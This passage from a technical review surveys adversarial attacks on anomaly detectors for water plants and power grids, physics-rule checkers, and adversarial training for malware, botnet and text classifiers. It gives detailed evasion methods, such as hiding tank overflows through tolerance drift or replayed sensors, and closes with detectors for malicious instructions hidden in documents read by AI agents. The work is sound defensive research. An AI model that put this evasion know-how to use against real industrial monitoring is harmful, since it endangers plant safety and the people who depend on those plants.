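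Their other results do not support this as a general rule. On WADI, replaying three or more well-chosen sensors lowered the detection rate. Even on BATADAL, replaying one controller's sensors lowered the rate from 60% to 36%, almost as far as the more elaborate attacks did. This is probably because some groups of sensors depend mostly on each other, so replaying a whole group creates few contradictions.

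The search attack reduced detection from 68% to 12% by altering readings from only 4 of the 82 WADI sensors. The learned attack took about 5 milliseconds per set of readings, well within the one second between WADI's recordings. The researchers also ran the detector live on the testbed and repeated five of the recorded manipulations. It detected four of them without concealment and none when either attack altered the readings. However, these tests had no separate rule checker, and in the ConAML experiments more than 90% of the grid readings from the autoencoder method broke the physical laws.

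In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues gave the attacker the harder goal of triggering no alarms throughout an attack on SWaT. Their detector, an LSTM (a neural network that keeps a memory of earlier inputs), predicted each reading from the previous 100 seconds of data.

An attacker with a copy of this kind of detector can compute its next prediction and send exactly that value as the sensor's reading. The error on that sensor is then zero, whatever the true state of the water. This does not remove errors on sensors the attacker does not control, so Zizzo and colleagues followed it with gradient-based optimisation where necessary.

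This optimisation is harder than it is for images. Changing a reading alters both the detector's later predictions and the values it compares them with, so a step that should lower the error can raise it. The researchers needed an optimiser that searched for a suitable step length at each step.

When the detector monitored only 12 flow and level sensors, it detected 24 of 34 physical attacks. The attacker could hide 23 of these by falsifying 2.87 sensors on average. When the detector also monitored pumps and valves, for a total of 26 channels, it detected 29 attacks, and the attacker could hide 27 of them by falsifying 3.74 channels on average. Replay needed 10.26 channels on average and failed six times.

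The attacker in these tests had extensive information, including a copy of the detector and an accurate forecast of how the plant would behave. The attacks were less reliable when the attacker lacked the exact detector. Against a newly trained network of the same design, 18 of the 23 attacks still worked in the first setting and 15 of the 27 in the second.

Both teams also let the attacker falsify the detector's copy of the readings without changing what the controllers received. Zizzo and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the same false readings had to both fool the detector and carry out the physical attack. Its researchers found no effective attack, even with full knowledge of the detector and of the plant's future states. This suggests that a detector is harder to fool when it reads the same data as the controllers, although one failed search cannot show that such attacks are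 impossible.

### Passing the rule checker as well

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, attacked a neural detector and a rule checker together. The neural detector predicts the next readings and adds up the errors over time. Like the fast gradient sign method, the attack follows the sign of the gradient. It changes sensor readings by 1% or 10% and switches the reported states of pumps and valves. The attack is meant to cause false alarms during normal operation and prevent true alarms during a physical attack.

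On SWaT, changing only the sensor readings by 1% reduced the detector's accuracy from 89.4% to 52.4%. Changing the sensor readings by 10% and the pumps and valves as well reduced it to 28.8%. On WADI, the same two attacks reduced accuracy from 71.4% to 52.9% and 32.2%, respectively.

SWaT's rule checker caught 88% of the adversarial readings from the stronger attack, and accuracy recovered to 86.1%. One rule about two pumps accounted for 71% of the readings caught, and the readings never broke seven of the other rules.

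The attacker then adjusted the reported pump and valve states with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the most promising candidates. It searched for the smallest change that passed the rules, using only whether each candidate passed. The adjusted readings got past the rule checker and kept the neural detector's accuracy down at 39.6%. This part of the test covers only SWaT because WADI had no rule checker. A real attacker would also need a copy of the rules to practise on, because each failed attempt on the plant's own checker would raise an alarm.

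The drop in accuracy overstates how well the attack evades detection. Under the combined attack, the detector's recall fell from 86% to 76%, but its precision fell from 96% to 14%, so most of the damage was false alarms. False alarms are also dangerous if operators learn to ignore alarms, but they are a different problem from an undetected attack.

The two accuracy figures are also hard to compare, because Jia and colleagues relabelled the records as attacks or non-attacks after adding the noise. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 60% of the records were labelled as attacks before the relabelling and about 12% after it. The researchers did not test whether the altered readings could lead to damage in the plant.

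### What training on adversarial examples has achieved

Erba and colleagues write that adversarial training "does not apply" to their detector, an autoencoder, because it learns only from normal data. A defender could still train it on slightly altered normal readings, but this would teach it to reconstruct altered readings well, which should reduce false alarms without making a hidden attack easier to notice.

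For adversarial detection, Jia and colleagues left their detector unchanged and trained separate classifiers to distinguish original readings from adversarial ones. Classifiers of this kind failed to train at all in Li and colleagues' power-grid test, but training worked on the water data. The table gives accuracy on SWaT when half the test data was adversarial, so guessing would score 50%. "All" means the attack also changed pumps and valves.

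| Classifier and training noise | Sensors, 1% | Sensors, 10% | All, 1% | All, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, sensors 1% | 99% | 99% | 78% | 96% |
| Neural network, sensors 10% | 50% | 99% | 54% | 64% |
| Neural network, all 1% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 99% |
| Neural network, all 10% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Random forest, sensors 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Random forest, sensors 10% | 50% | 99% | 50% | 99% |
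| Random forest, all 1% | 52% | 56% | 100% | 99% |
| Random forest, all 10% | 50% | 94% | 98% | 100% |

Both classifiers were almost perfect against the noise they had trained on, but often no better than guessing against weaker noise. The random forest trained on the faintest noise recognised all four kinds, which suggests that a defender should train on the smallest changes an attacker might use. On WADI, the random forest scored at least 99% in every combination, but the neural network again failed in some.

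None of these attacks was designed to evade the new classifiers. The table also leaves out the readings that the genetic algorithm adjusted to pass the rules. Carlini and Wagner easily defeated similar image detectors once they included the detector in the attack, and this test gives no evidence that the water-plant detectors would do better.

Detectors based on decision trees need labelled attacks anyway, so adding adversarial examples to their training data is straightforward. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (Anthi, Williams and colleagues, 2020) does this with data from a small power-system testbed. The attack changes the input values that most affect the classification. It lowered a random forest's performance by 16 percentage points and a single decision tree's by 20. Both classifiers improved after re-training on some of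 the adversarial examples.

This was re-training in the strict sense, and the study did not include a new attack on the re-trained trees. The improvement therefore shows that the trees learned to recognise the old examples, but it does not show how they would perform against an attacker who adapted to them.

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, report a more impressive result of 95% accuracy on real attacks on SWaT. They used the same kind of attack to make 112,480 adversarial examples from the recorded attacks, added them to 410,400 normal records and trained three tree-based detectors on the mixture.

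Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 12% of the test records were attacks. The random forest labelled every record normal and was still 88% accurate. The best detector, gradient boosting, caught 34,060 of the 53,900 attack records (63%) without false alarms. A single decision tree caught 59% of attack records in its best run but only 46 records in its worst.

The test data also contained the attacks from which Mustafa and colleagues had made the training examples. The detectors had trained on altered copies of these records, though not on the originals, so the result does not show that they would detect a new kind of attack. It also does not measure robustness to adversarial examples, because the test records were ordinary physical attacks.

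### What a conservation law rules out

The simplest physical check in a water plant is that water does not appear or vanish. If a tank has a constant cross-section A, its level L changes over a short time Δt by

ΔL = (Q_in − Q_out) · Δt / A

Q_in and Q_out are the flows into and out of the tank. In a tank with a cross-section of 1 square metre and a net inflow of half a litre a second, the level rises by 2.5 mm in five seconds. An attacker who reports a constant level while the tank fills violates the physical law by 2.5 mm in every five-second interval.

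Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, derived such rules automatically from normal data. Some were tank balances like this one, and others linked the state of a pump or valve to the flow behind it. Because real meters are noisy, each rule had a tolerance of 1.5 times the error that only 0.1% of normal readings exceeded.

A set of five rules detected 12 of the 35 recorded attacks on SWaT, and a set of nine detected 20. The larger set detected most of the longest attacks, so it accounted for 82% of all attack records. Its results partly reflect hindsight, because Nijsse and colleagues loosened their criteria for accepting a rule after the smaller set had missed a ten-hour attack. About 0.36% of normal records broke one of the nine rules. With a record every five seconds, this would cause two or three false alarms an hour if each of those records triggered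 an alarm.

How well the method protects a plant depends on the plant's meters. On WADI, the method found no reliable tank balance because the plant does not meter all the water its consumers draw, and the seven remaining rules exposed only 3 of 14 attacks. On a testbed with a boiler and a steam turbine, it found three weak balances and no links between actuators and flows, and these balances rejected none of the falsified data.

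Attackers can also evade rule-based detectors by keeping the reported readings constant. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) rebuilt an earlier detector that learns rules of the form "if this happens, that must follow". On BATADAL, it flagged 47% of attack records, but only 0.05% when the attacker replaced every reading with its long-term average, because the conditions that trigger the rules never occurred. Falsifying 4 of the 43 variables reduced detection to 1.4%. The rebuilt detector had not matched the published results on SWaT and WADI, so the original may be somewhat stronger.

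Another detector resisted this trick. It compares three sensor readings from a simulated version of SWaT with the same three readings 100 time steps later, so it checks both how the sensors relate to each other and how they change. It flagged every attack record even when the attacker sent constant values or random noise on all three sensors. Detection fell to 77% when the attacker replayed earlier readings on two sensors, and to zero when the attacker did so on all three. When Erba and Tippenhauer removed either the comparison between sensors or the comparison over time, sending constant values defeated the detector completely. They did not try gradient-based attacks on it.

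### What it leaves open to an attacker who knows it

An attacker who controls the level sensor and one flow meter can report any level, then choose a false flow that satisfies the balance. In the example, reporting equal inflow and outflow would explain the constant level. Replayed readings from all the tank's sensors also satisfy the balance, except perhaps when the replay starts or stops.

The tolerance lets an attacker falsify the level even without the flow meters. If a rule allows an error of 1 mm every five seconds, an attacker can shift the reported change in level by that much each time. After an hour, the reported level could be 720 mm away from the true one, more than enough to overflow or empty many tanks. Adding up the errors over time, as some of the neural detectors do, would reveal a drift in one direction.

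The same reasoning applies to platoons, in which automated vehicles drive close together and send each other their position and speed. A vehicle that travels at 20 metres a second but reports 15 must also report positions that advance by only 15 metres a second, or a simple check will expose the contradiction. If the attacker falsifies both, the messages are consistent, but after ten seconds the reported position is 50 metres behind the true one. The following vehicle's radar can detect this discrepancy because the attacker does not control the radar. A neural network can add knowledge of normal driving to such a check, but it cannot replace the independent measurement.

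Nijsse and colleagues have come closest to measuring how much physical laws restrict an attacker, though they studied a different kind of attack. In their simulation, ten plants train a shared detector without exchanging their data. Three are malicious and train on recorded attacks labelled as normal operation, so the shared detector learns to ignore those attacks. Before accepting a plant's contribution, the system checks whether more than 1% of the plant's training records break the physical rules.

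Without this check, the malicious plants lowered detection of the chosen attacks by 11.7 percentage points under the simplest way of combining the contributions. An informed attacker then changed the sensor readings as little as possible to satisfy the nine rules. Across five ways of combining the contributions, these changes alone reduced the damage by about 55%. Rejecting the batches that still failed the check raised the reduction to 78% (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%).

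The rules therefore reduced the attack's effect by about half, but the attacker could still get past them. Before the adjustment, 3 of 60 malicious batches passed the check, and afterwards 38 did. With only five rules, the number that passed rose from 24 to 51.

The 55% may understate what an informed attacker could achieve, because the attacker in this test looked for the smallest correction that passed the rules, not for the most harmful data that would pass. On the other hand, one of the corrected batches contained a flow of −62 cubic metres an hour, which a simple limit on each meter's range could have caught.

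These figures also describe false training data, and the proportion could be quite different for false readings sent to a trained detector. Jia and colleagues' 88% can't fill this gap because it is the share of attacks that broke the rules when the attacker ignored them. A direct measurement would compare the greatest physical damage an attacker can hide with and without the rule checker, using an attack designed for each case. None of the water-plant tests described here makes that comparison.

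## When unrealistic training examples protect against realistic attacks

Training examples that could never occur in practice sometimes protect a model against real attacks as well as realistic examples do, and sometimes do nothing. Defenders would like to use them because they can be much faster to make. Dyrmishi and colleagues, who compared the two directly, needed 45.3 seconds on average to produce one altered malware program that still worked, whereas PGD took only 0.002 seconds to change the numbers that describe a program. At those rates, 1,500 training examples take about 19 hours to make as working programs and 3 seconds with PGD.

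Their tests use non-physical constraints. A reworded sentence must keep its meaning, network traffic must follow its protocols, and an altered program must still run. But the defender faces much the same problem as a grid operator. A real attacker can make only certain combinations of changes, some of them large, while the attack that takes little compute changes values independently. The traffic data is the closest to meter readings because equations link its values. For example, the number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection.

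### Text, network traffic and malware

In each test, Dyrmishi and colleagues trained one model on unrealistic examples and another on the same number of realistic ones, then ran a realistic attack on both.

The text experiments used DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, tweets and news. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, changes letters, so "poorly executed comedy" becomes "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic one, TextFooler, substitutes synonyms and produces "faintly executed comedy". A language checker caught 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. Fine-tuning consisted of one ordinary epoch and four on adversarial examples. A second synonym attack, PWWS, was used only for testing.

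The network detectors look for traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. For these detectors, PGD was compared with FENCE, a gradient attack that adjusts related values together to keep the traffic feasible. All of FENCE's examples satisfied the known constraints, while none of PGD's did. Both defences used adversarial training in the strict sense.

The malware detector was a random forest that classified Windows programs using 24,222 numerical features. The realistic attack, AIMED, rewrites the program and runs it on an isolated machine to check that it still works. The other attacks, PGD and a genetic search called MoEvA2, changed only the features. The researchers ran MoEvA2 with and without constraints on the features. They re-trained the forest on examples made from 1,500 programs.

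The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack.

| Data | Attack in the test | Ordinary training | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Tweets | PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| News | PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
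| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware, PGD | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |
| Malware, MoEvA2 with constraints | AIMED | 76.25% | 75.75% | 95.24% |
| Malware, MoEvA2 without constraints | AIMED | 76.25% | 75.35% | 95.24% |

On text, training on misspelled examples gave 36% to 56% of the improvement that realistic examples gave against PWWS. Against TextFooler, it gave only 12% to 31%, but that comparison favours the model trained on TextFooler. On malware, the gain from PGD was about six of the 1,069 test programs. Even the MoEvA2 examples that satisfied every listed constraint didn't help, so satisfying the listed feature constraints was not enough to imitate a rewritten program.

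The botnet scores count only botnet traffic, so a detector that flagged all traffic would also reach 100%. On Neris, the AUC on unaltered traffic hardly changed, from 97.5% to 97.3%, so the detector still ranked botnet traffic above normal traffic. But AUC doesn't measure how many false alarms the detector raised at its working threshold. The Rbot detector had an AUC of only 63.5% before any adversarial training, so its perfect score under attack means little.

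Training on a larger number of unrealistic examples did not help where a small number had failed. Dyrmishi and colleagues extended the text training from 5 epochs to 20 and raised the number of malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000, but neither change closed the gap. They conclude that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement at a small scale, they never will. A fourfold increase is limited evidence for that claim, although the flat malware results suggest that the kind of example mattered more than the number.

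### Direction and size

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing the changes that the two kinds of attack make to the same input. They compare the directions of two changes, u and v, using cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

They measure an attack's size by its aggressiveness, which is the distance the attack moves an input divided by the distance from that input to the nearest correctly classified example of the target class. If an attack moves a botnet record by 2 and the nearest normal record is 4 away, the aggressiveness is 0.5. The table gives the averages.

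| Data | Cosine similarity | Size, unrealistic | Size, realistic | Protection from unrealistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Full |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Full |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Full |
| Malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | Almost none |

The two measures distinguish malware from the other cases, but they do not explain why protection was full for botnets and only partial for text. Neris and the film reviews have almost the same cosine similarity. Realistic and unrealistic changes are nearly the same size for text, while on Neris and Virut the realistic changes were about four times as large. Dyrmishi and colleagues call these sizes similar because the differences, 0.37 and 0.41, are small compared with the difference for malware.

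A cosine similarity of 0.88 also leaves a sizable difference between the realistic and unrealistic changes. The angle between them is about 28 degrees, so the component of the realistic change perpendicular to the unrealistic one is 47% as long as the realistic change itself. For malware, the figure is 92%.

The text figures are hard to compare with the others because they come from the classifier's last hidden layer instead of its input. That layer separates the classes, so any attack that changes the classifier's prediction has to move the text's representation towards the other class. Two attacks may therefore look alike in that layer even if they change the words in very different ways.

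The malware average probably depends on a few extreme programs. The published standard deviation for MoEvA2's size is 629, which is impossible for about 1,500 non-negative ratios that average 0.02. That figure probably belongs to AIMED, whose standard deviation is listed as zero.

The tests also used different models and training methods. In the malware test, the researchers computed the PGD examples on a separate neural network, because a random forest has no gradients. The forest may already have classified many of them correctly, in which case re-training on them would have changed it little. AIMED generated its examples to fool the forest itself. To isolate the effects of direction and size, a test would have to vary them while keeping the model and training method fixed.

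In the botnet data, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. This suggests a mechanism for the protection, since a detector that learns to rely less on that feature when trained against one attack should also resist the other.

### Whether the training covers the real attack

The containment argument offers another explanation. In the botnet test, PGD and FENCE had the same 2-norm limit of 12, so the changes allowed to PGD included every feasible change allowed to FENCE. A detector that withstood every change allowed to PGD would therefore also withstand FENCE.

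The malware training covered much less, because PGD's largest changes were far smaller than AIMED's. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) similarly criticises general defences for assuming small changes when malware writers can make large ones. In the text test, neither attack set contained the other, since changing letters does not normally produce a synonym.

The containment explanation therefore fits all three results, including the difference between text and botnets. But three cases cannot confirm it any better than they confirm the explanation based on direction and size.

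### PDF malware

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) ran a better controlled comparison in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. They used one type of classifier, one training procedure and one main attack, and varied the features that described each PDF file. Two detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, recorded which structural paths a file contained. Two versions of a third detector, PDFRate, used the file's content and metadata, such as keyword counts.

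The realistic attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF, then runs the file to check that it still does harm. The unrealistic attack changes the features directly and minimises

f(x) + λ‖x − x_M‖²

Here f is the detector's maliciousness score, x_M describes the original file and λ sets how heavily changes to it are penalized. Larger changes are penalized more, but there is no fixed limit on their size. Tong and colleagues ran the attack against the current detector, added the new examples to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the cycle.

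The next table gives the share of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML failed to fool the detector.

| Detector | Ordinary training | Unrealistic examples | Unrealistic, some features fixed | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost (structure) | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | – | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

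Training on unrealistic examples helped every detector that needed it, and on the numerical version of PDFRate it worked slightly better than training on realistic ones. How well such training protects against realistic attacks can therefore depend on how the defender represents the input, even when the attack is the same.

The fourth column shows the results when the unrealistic attack was not allowed to change a few features that Tong and colleagues call conserved. Changing a conserved feature on its own disables the malware. One example is the path to a script that runs when the file opens. They found eight such features among SL2013's 6,087 and seven among Hidost's 961. Keeping these fixed closed most or all of the gap with realistic training. It also improved SL2013's performance on ordinary files, probably because the detector no longer had to recognise "malware" from which the attack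 had removed the harmful part.

A defender may therefore need only the few constraints that matter most. But Tong and colleagues defined conserved features only for yes-or-no values, so the method does not apply directly to meters, where physical laws constrain the relations between readings rather than individual readings.

### When realistic examples are too narrow

Training on one realistic attack can leave a model open to another. Tong and colleagues tested the detectors trained on EvadeML against MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add to a malicious file. In most cases, MalGAN's success rate against them was 100%. It never evaded the detectors trained on unrealistic examples with conserved features held fixed. The researchers did not build actual PDFs for this attack, but argue its additions would be easy to make.

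A custom attack that exploited a flaw in how PDFRate read files gave a similar result. The numerical version of PDFRate resisted the attack on only 30% of files after training on EvadeML's examples, but on 100% after training on unrealistic ones. This is probably because the attack that generated the unrealistic examples could search combinations of features that EvadeML rarely or never produced.

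Dyrmishi and colleagues found no such weakness on text, where training on examples from TextFooler also protected against PWWS. Both attacks replace words with synonyms, so PWWS was a much easier test than MalGAN of whether protection carries over to another attack.

Realistic training examples also have to come from an attack that searches well. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, compared two attacks on Android malware detectors that transplant pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones. Both could use the same pieces, but the newer attack, also called REPLICANT, learned to choose them better. Adversarial training with REPLICANT kept the success rate of both attacks below 17%. Training with the older attack left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to REPLICANT. The protection weakened when the attacker had pieces that the defender had not used in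 training.

### Constraints in tables of data

Many adversarial examples that take little compute to generate are impossible because they break rules that link values. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned such rules from records of network traffic and phishing websites. Up to 82% of PGD's examples broke the rules. Sheatsley and colleagues then tried to repair the examples by changing the values most often involved in violations, and counted any example they couldn't repair as a failed attack. Enforcing the rules this way raised the model's accuracy under attack by up to 34%.

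This protection comes from checking the constraints, since the models were not re-trained. It is also weaker against an attack designed to obey the constraints. An attack that changed one value at a time violated the constraints in at most 10% of cases after ten steps, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and almost all of its examples could be repaired. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, reports success rates of 100% for most inputs with an attack that obeyed the constraints.

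In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested adversarial training against constraint-respecting attacks on a larger scale, with five datasets and five network designs. They did not compare realistic with unrealistic training examples, but their results help interpret those of Dyrmishi and colleagues.

Their botnet data matches Neris in size and in its share of botnet traffic, yet without any defence the five networks caught between 0% and 95.3% of the attacked traffic. The undefended Neris detector's 0% is therefore partly due to the detector itself. Adversarial training raised one network's detection rate from 40.8% to 94.0%. TabNet's rose only from 0% to 0.2%, because after training it flagged hardly any botnet traffic, attacked or not.

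On the malware data from Dyrmishi and colleagues, undefended networks kept 93% to 97% accuracy under an attack that combines MoEvA2 with a gradient method, while AIMED, which rewrites the program itself, had reduced the random forest's accuracy to 76.25%. The models differ, but the comparison suggests that attacks on the features miss most of the weaknesses an attacker can exploit by rewriting the program. If so, training on feature attacks would give the network few errors to correct.

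A detector can also have high accuracy under attack but flag too many legitimate inputs to be useful. Simonetto and colleagues attacked only phishing addresses, and adversarial training raised TabNet's accuracy under attack from 11.0% to 91.8%. But the precision and recall they report imply that the trained network flagged about 59% of legitimate addresses. Another network, RLN, improved from 10.8% to 56.2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from about 5% to 9%. On credit applications, adversarial training lowered one network's accuracy under attack from 53.6% to 12.1%, although the paper states that it improved robustness in all cases.

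Unrealistic attacks were also unreliable for testing. Among normally trained networks, robustness to attacks that ignored the physical constraints was unrelated to robustness to attacks that obeyed them.

### Cheaper realistic examples

There is less reason to train on unrealistic examples as realistic ones become faster to generate. CAPX, a method by Nishad and colleagues for finding one change that works on many inputs, was at least 45 times faster than the fastest earlier method on every dataset they tried. But CAPX cannot enforce the requirement that a rewritten program still runs, because it needs constraints that have a gradient.

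For text, a language model can supply realistic training examples. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, trained a detector for harmful instructions hidden in documents that AI agents read. One version was trained on PGD changes to the numerical representation of each sentence, which need not correspond to any real sentence. Another was trained on a language model's paraphrases of the instructions, which were not optimised against the detector. Both kinds of training helped, and the paraphrases generally gave somewhat better results.
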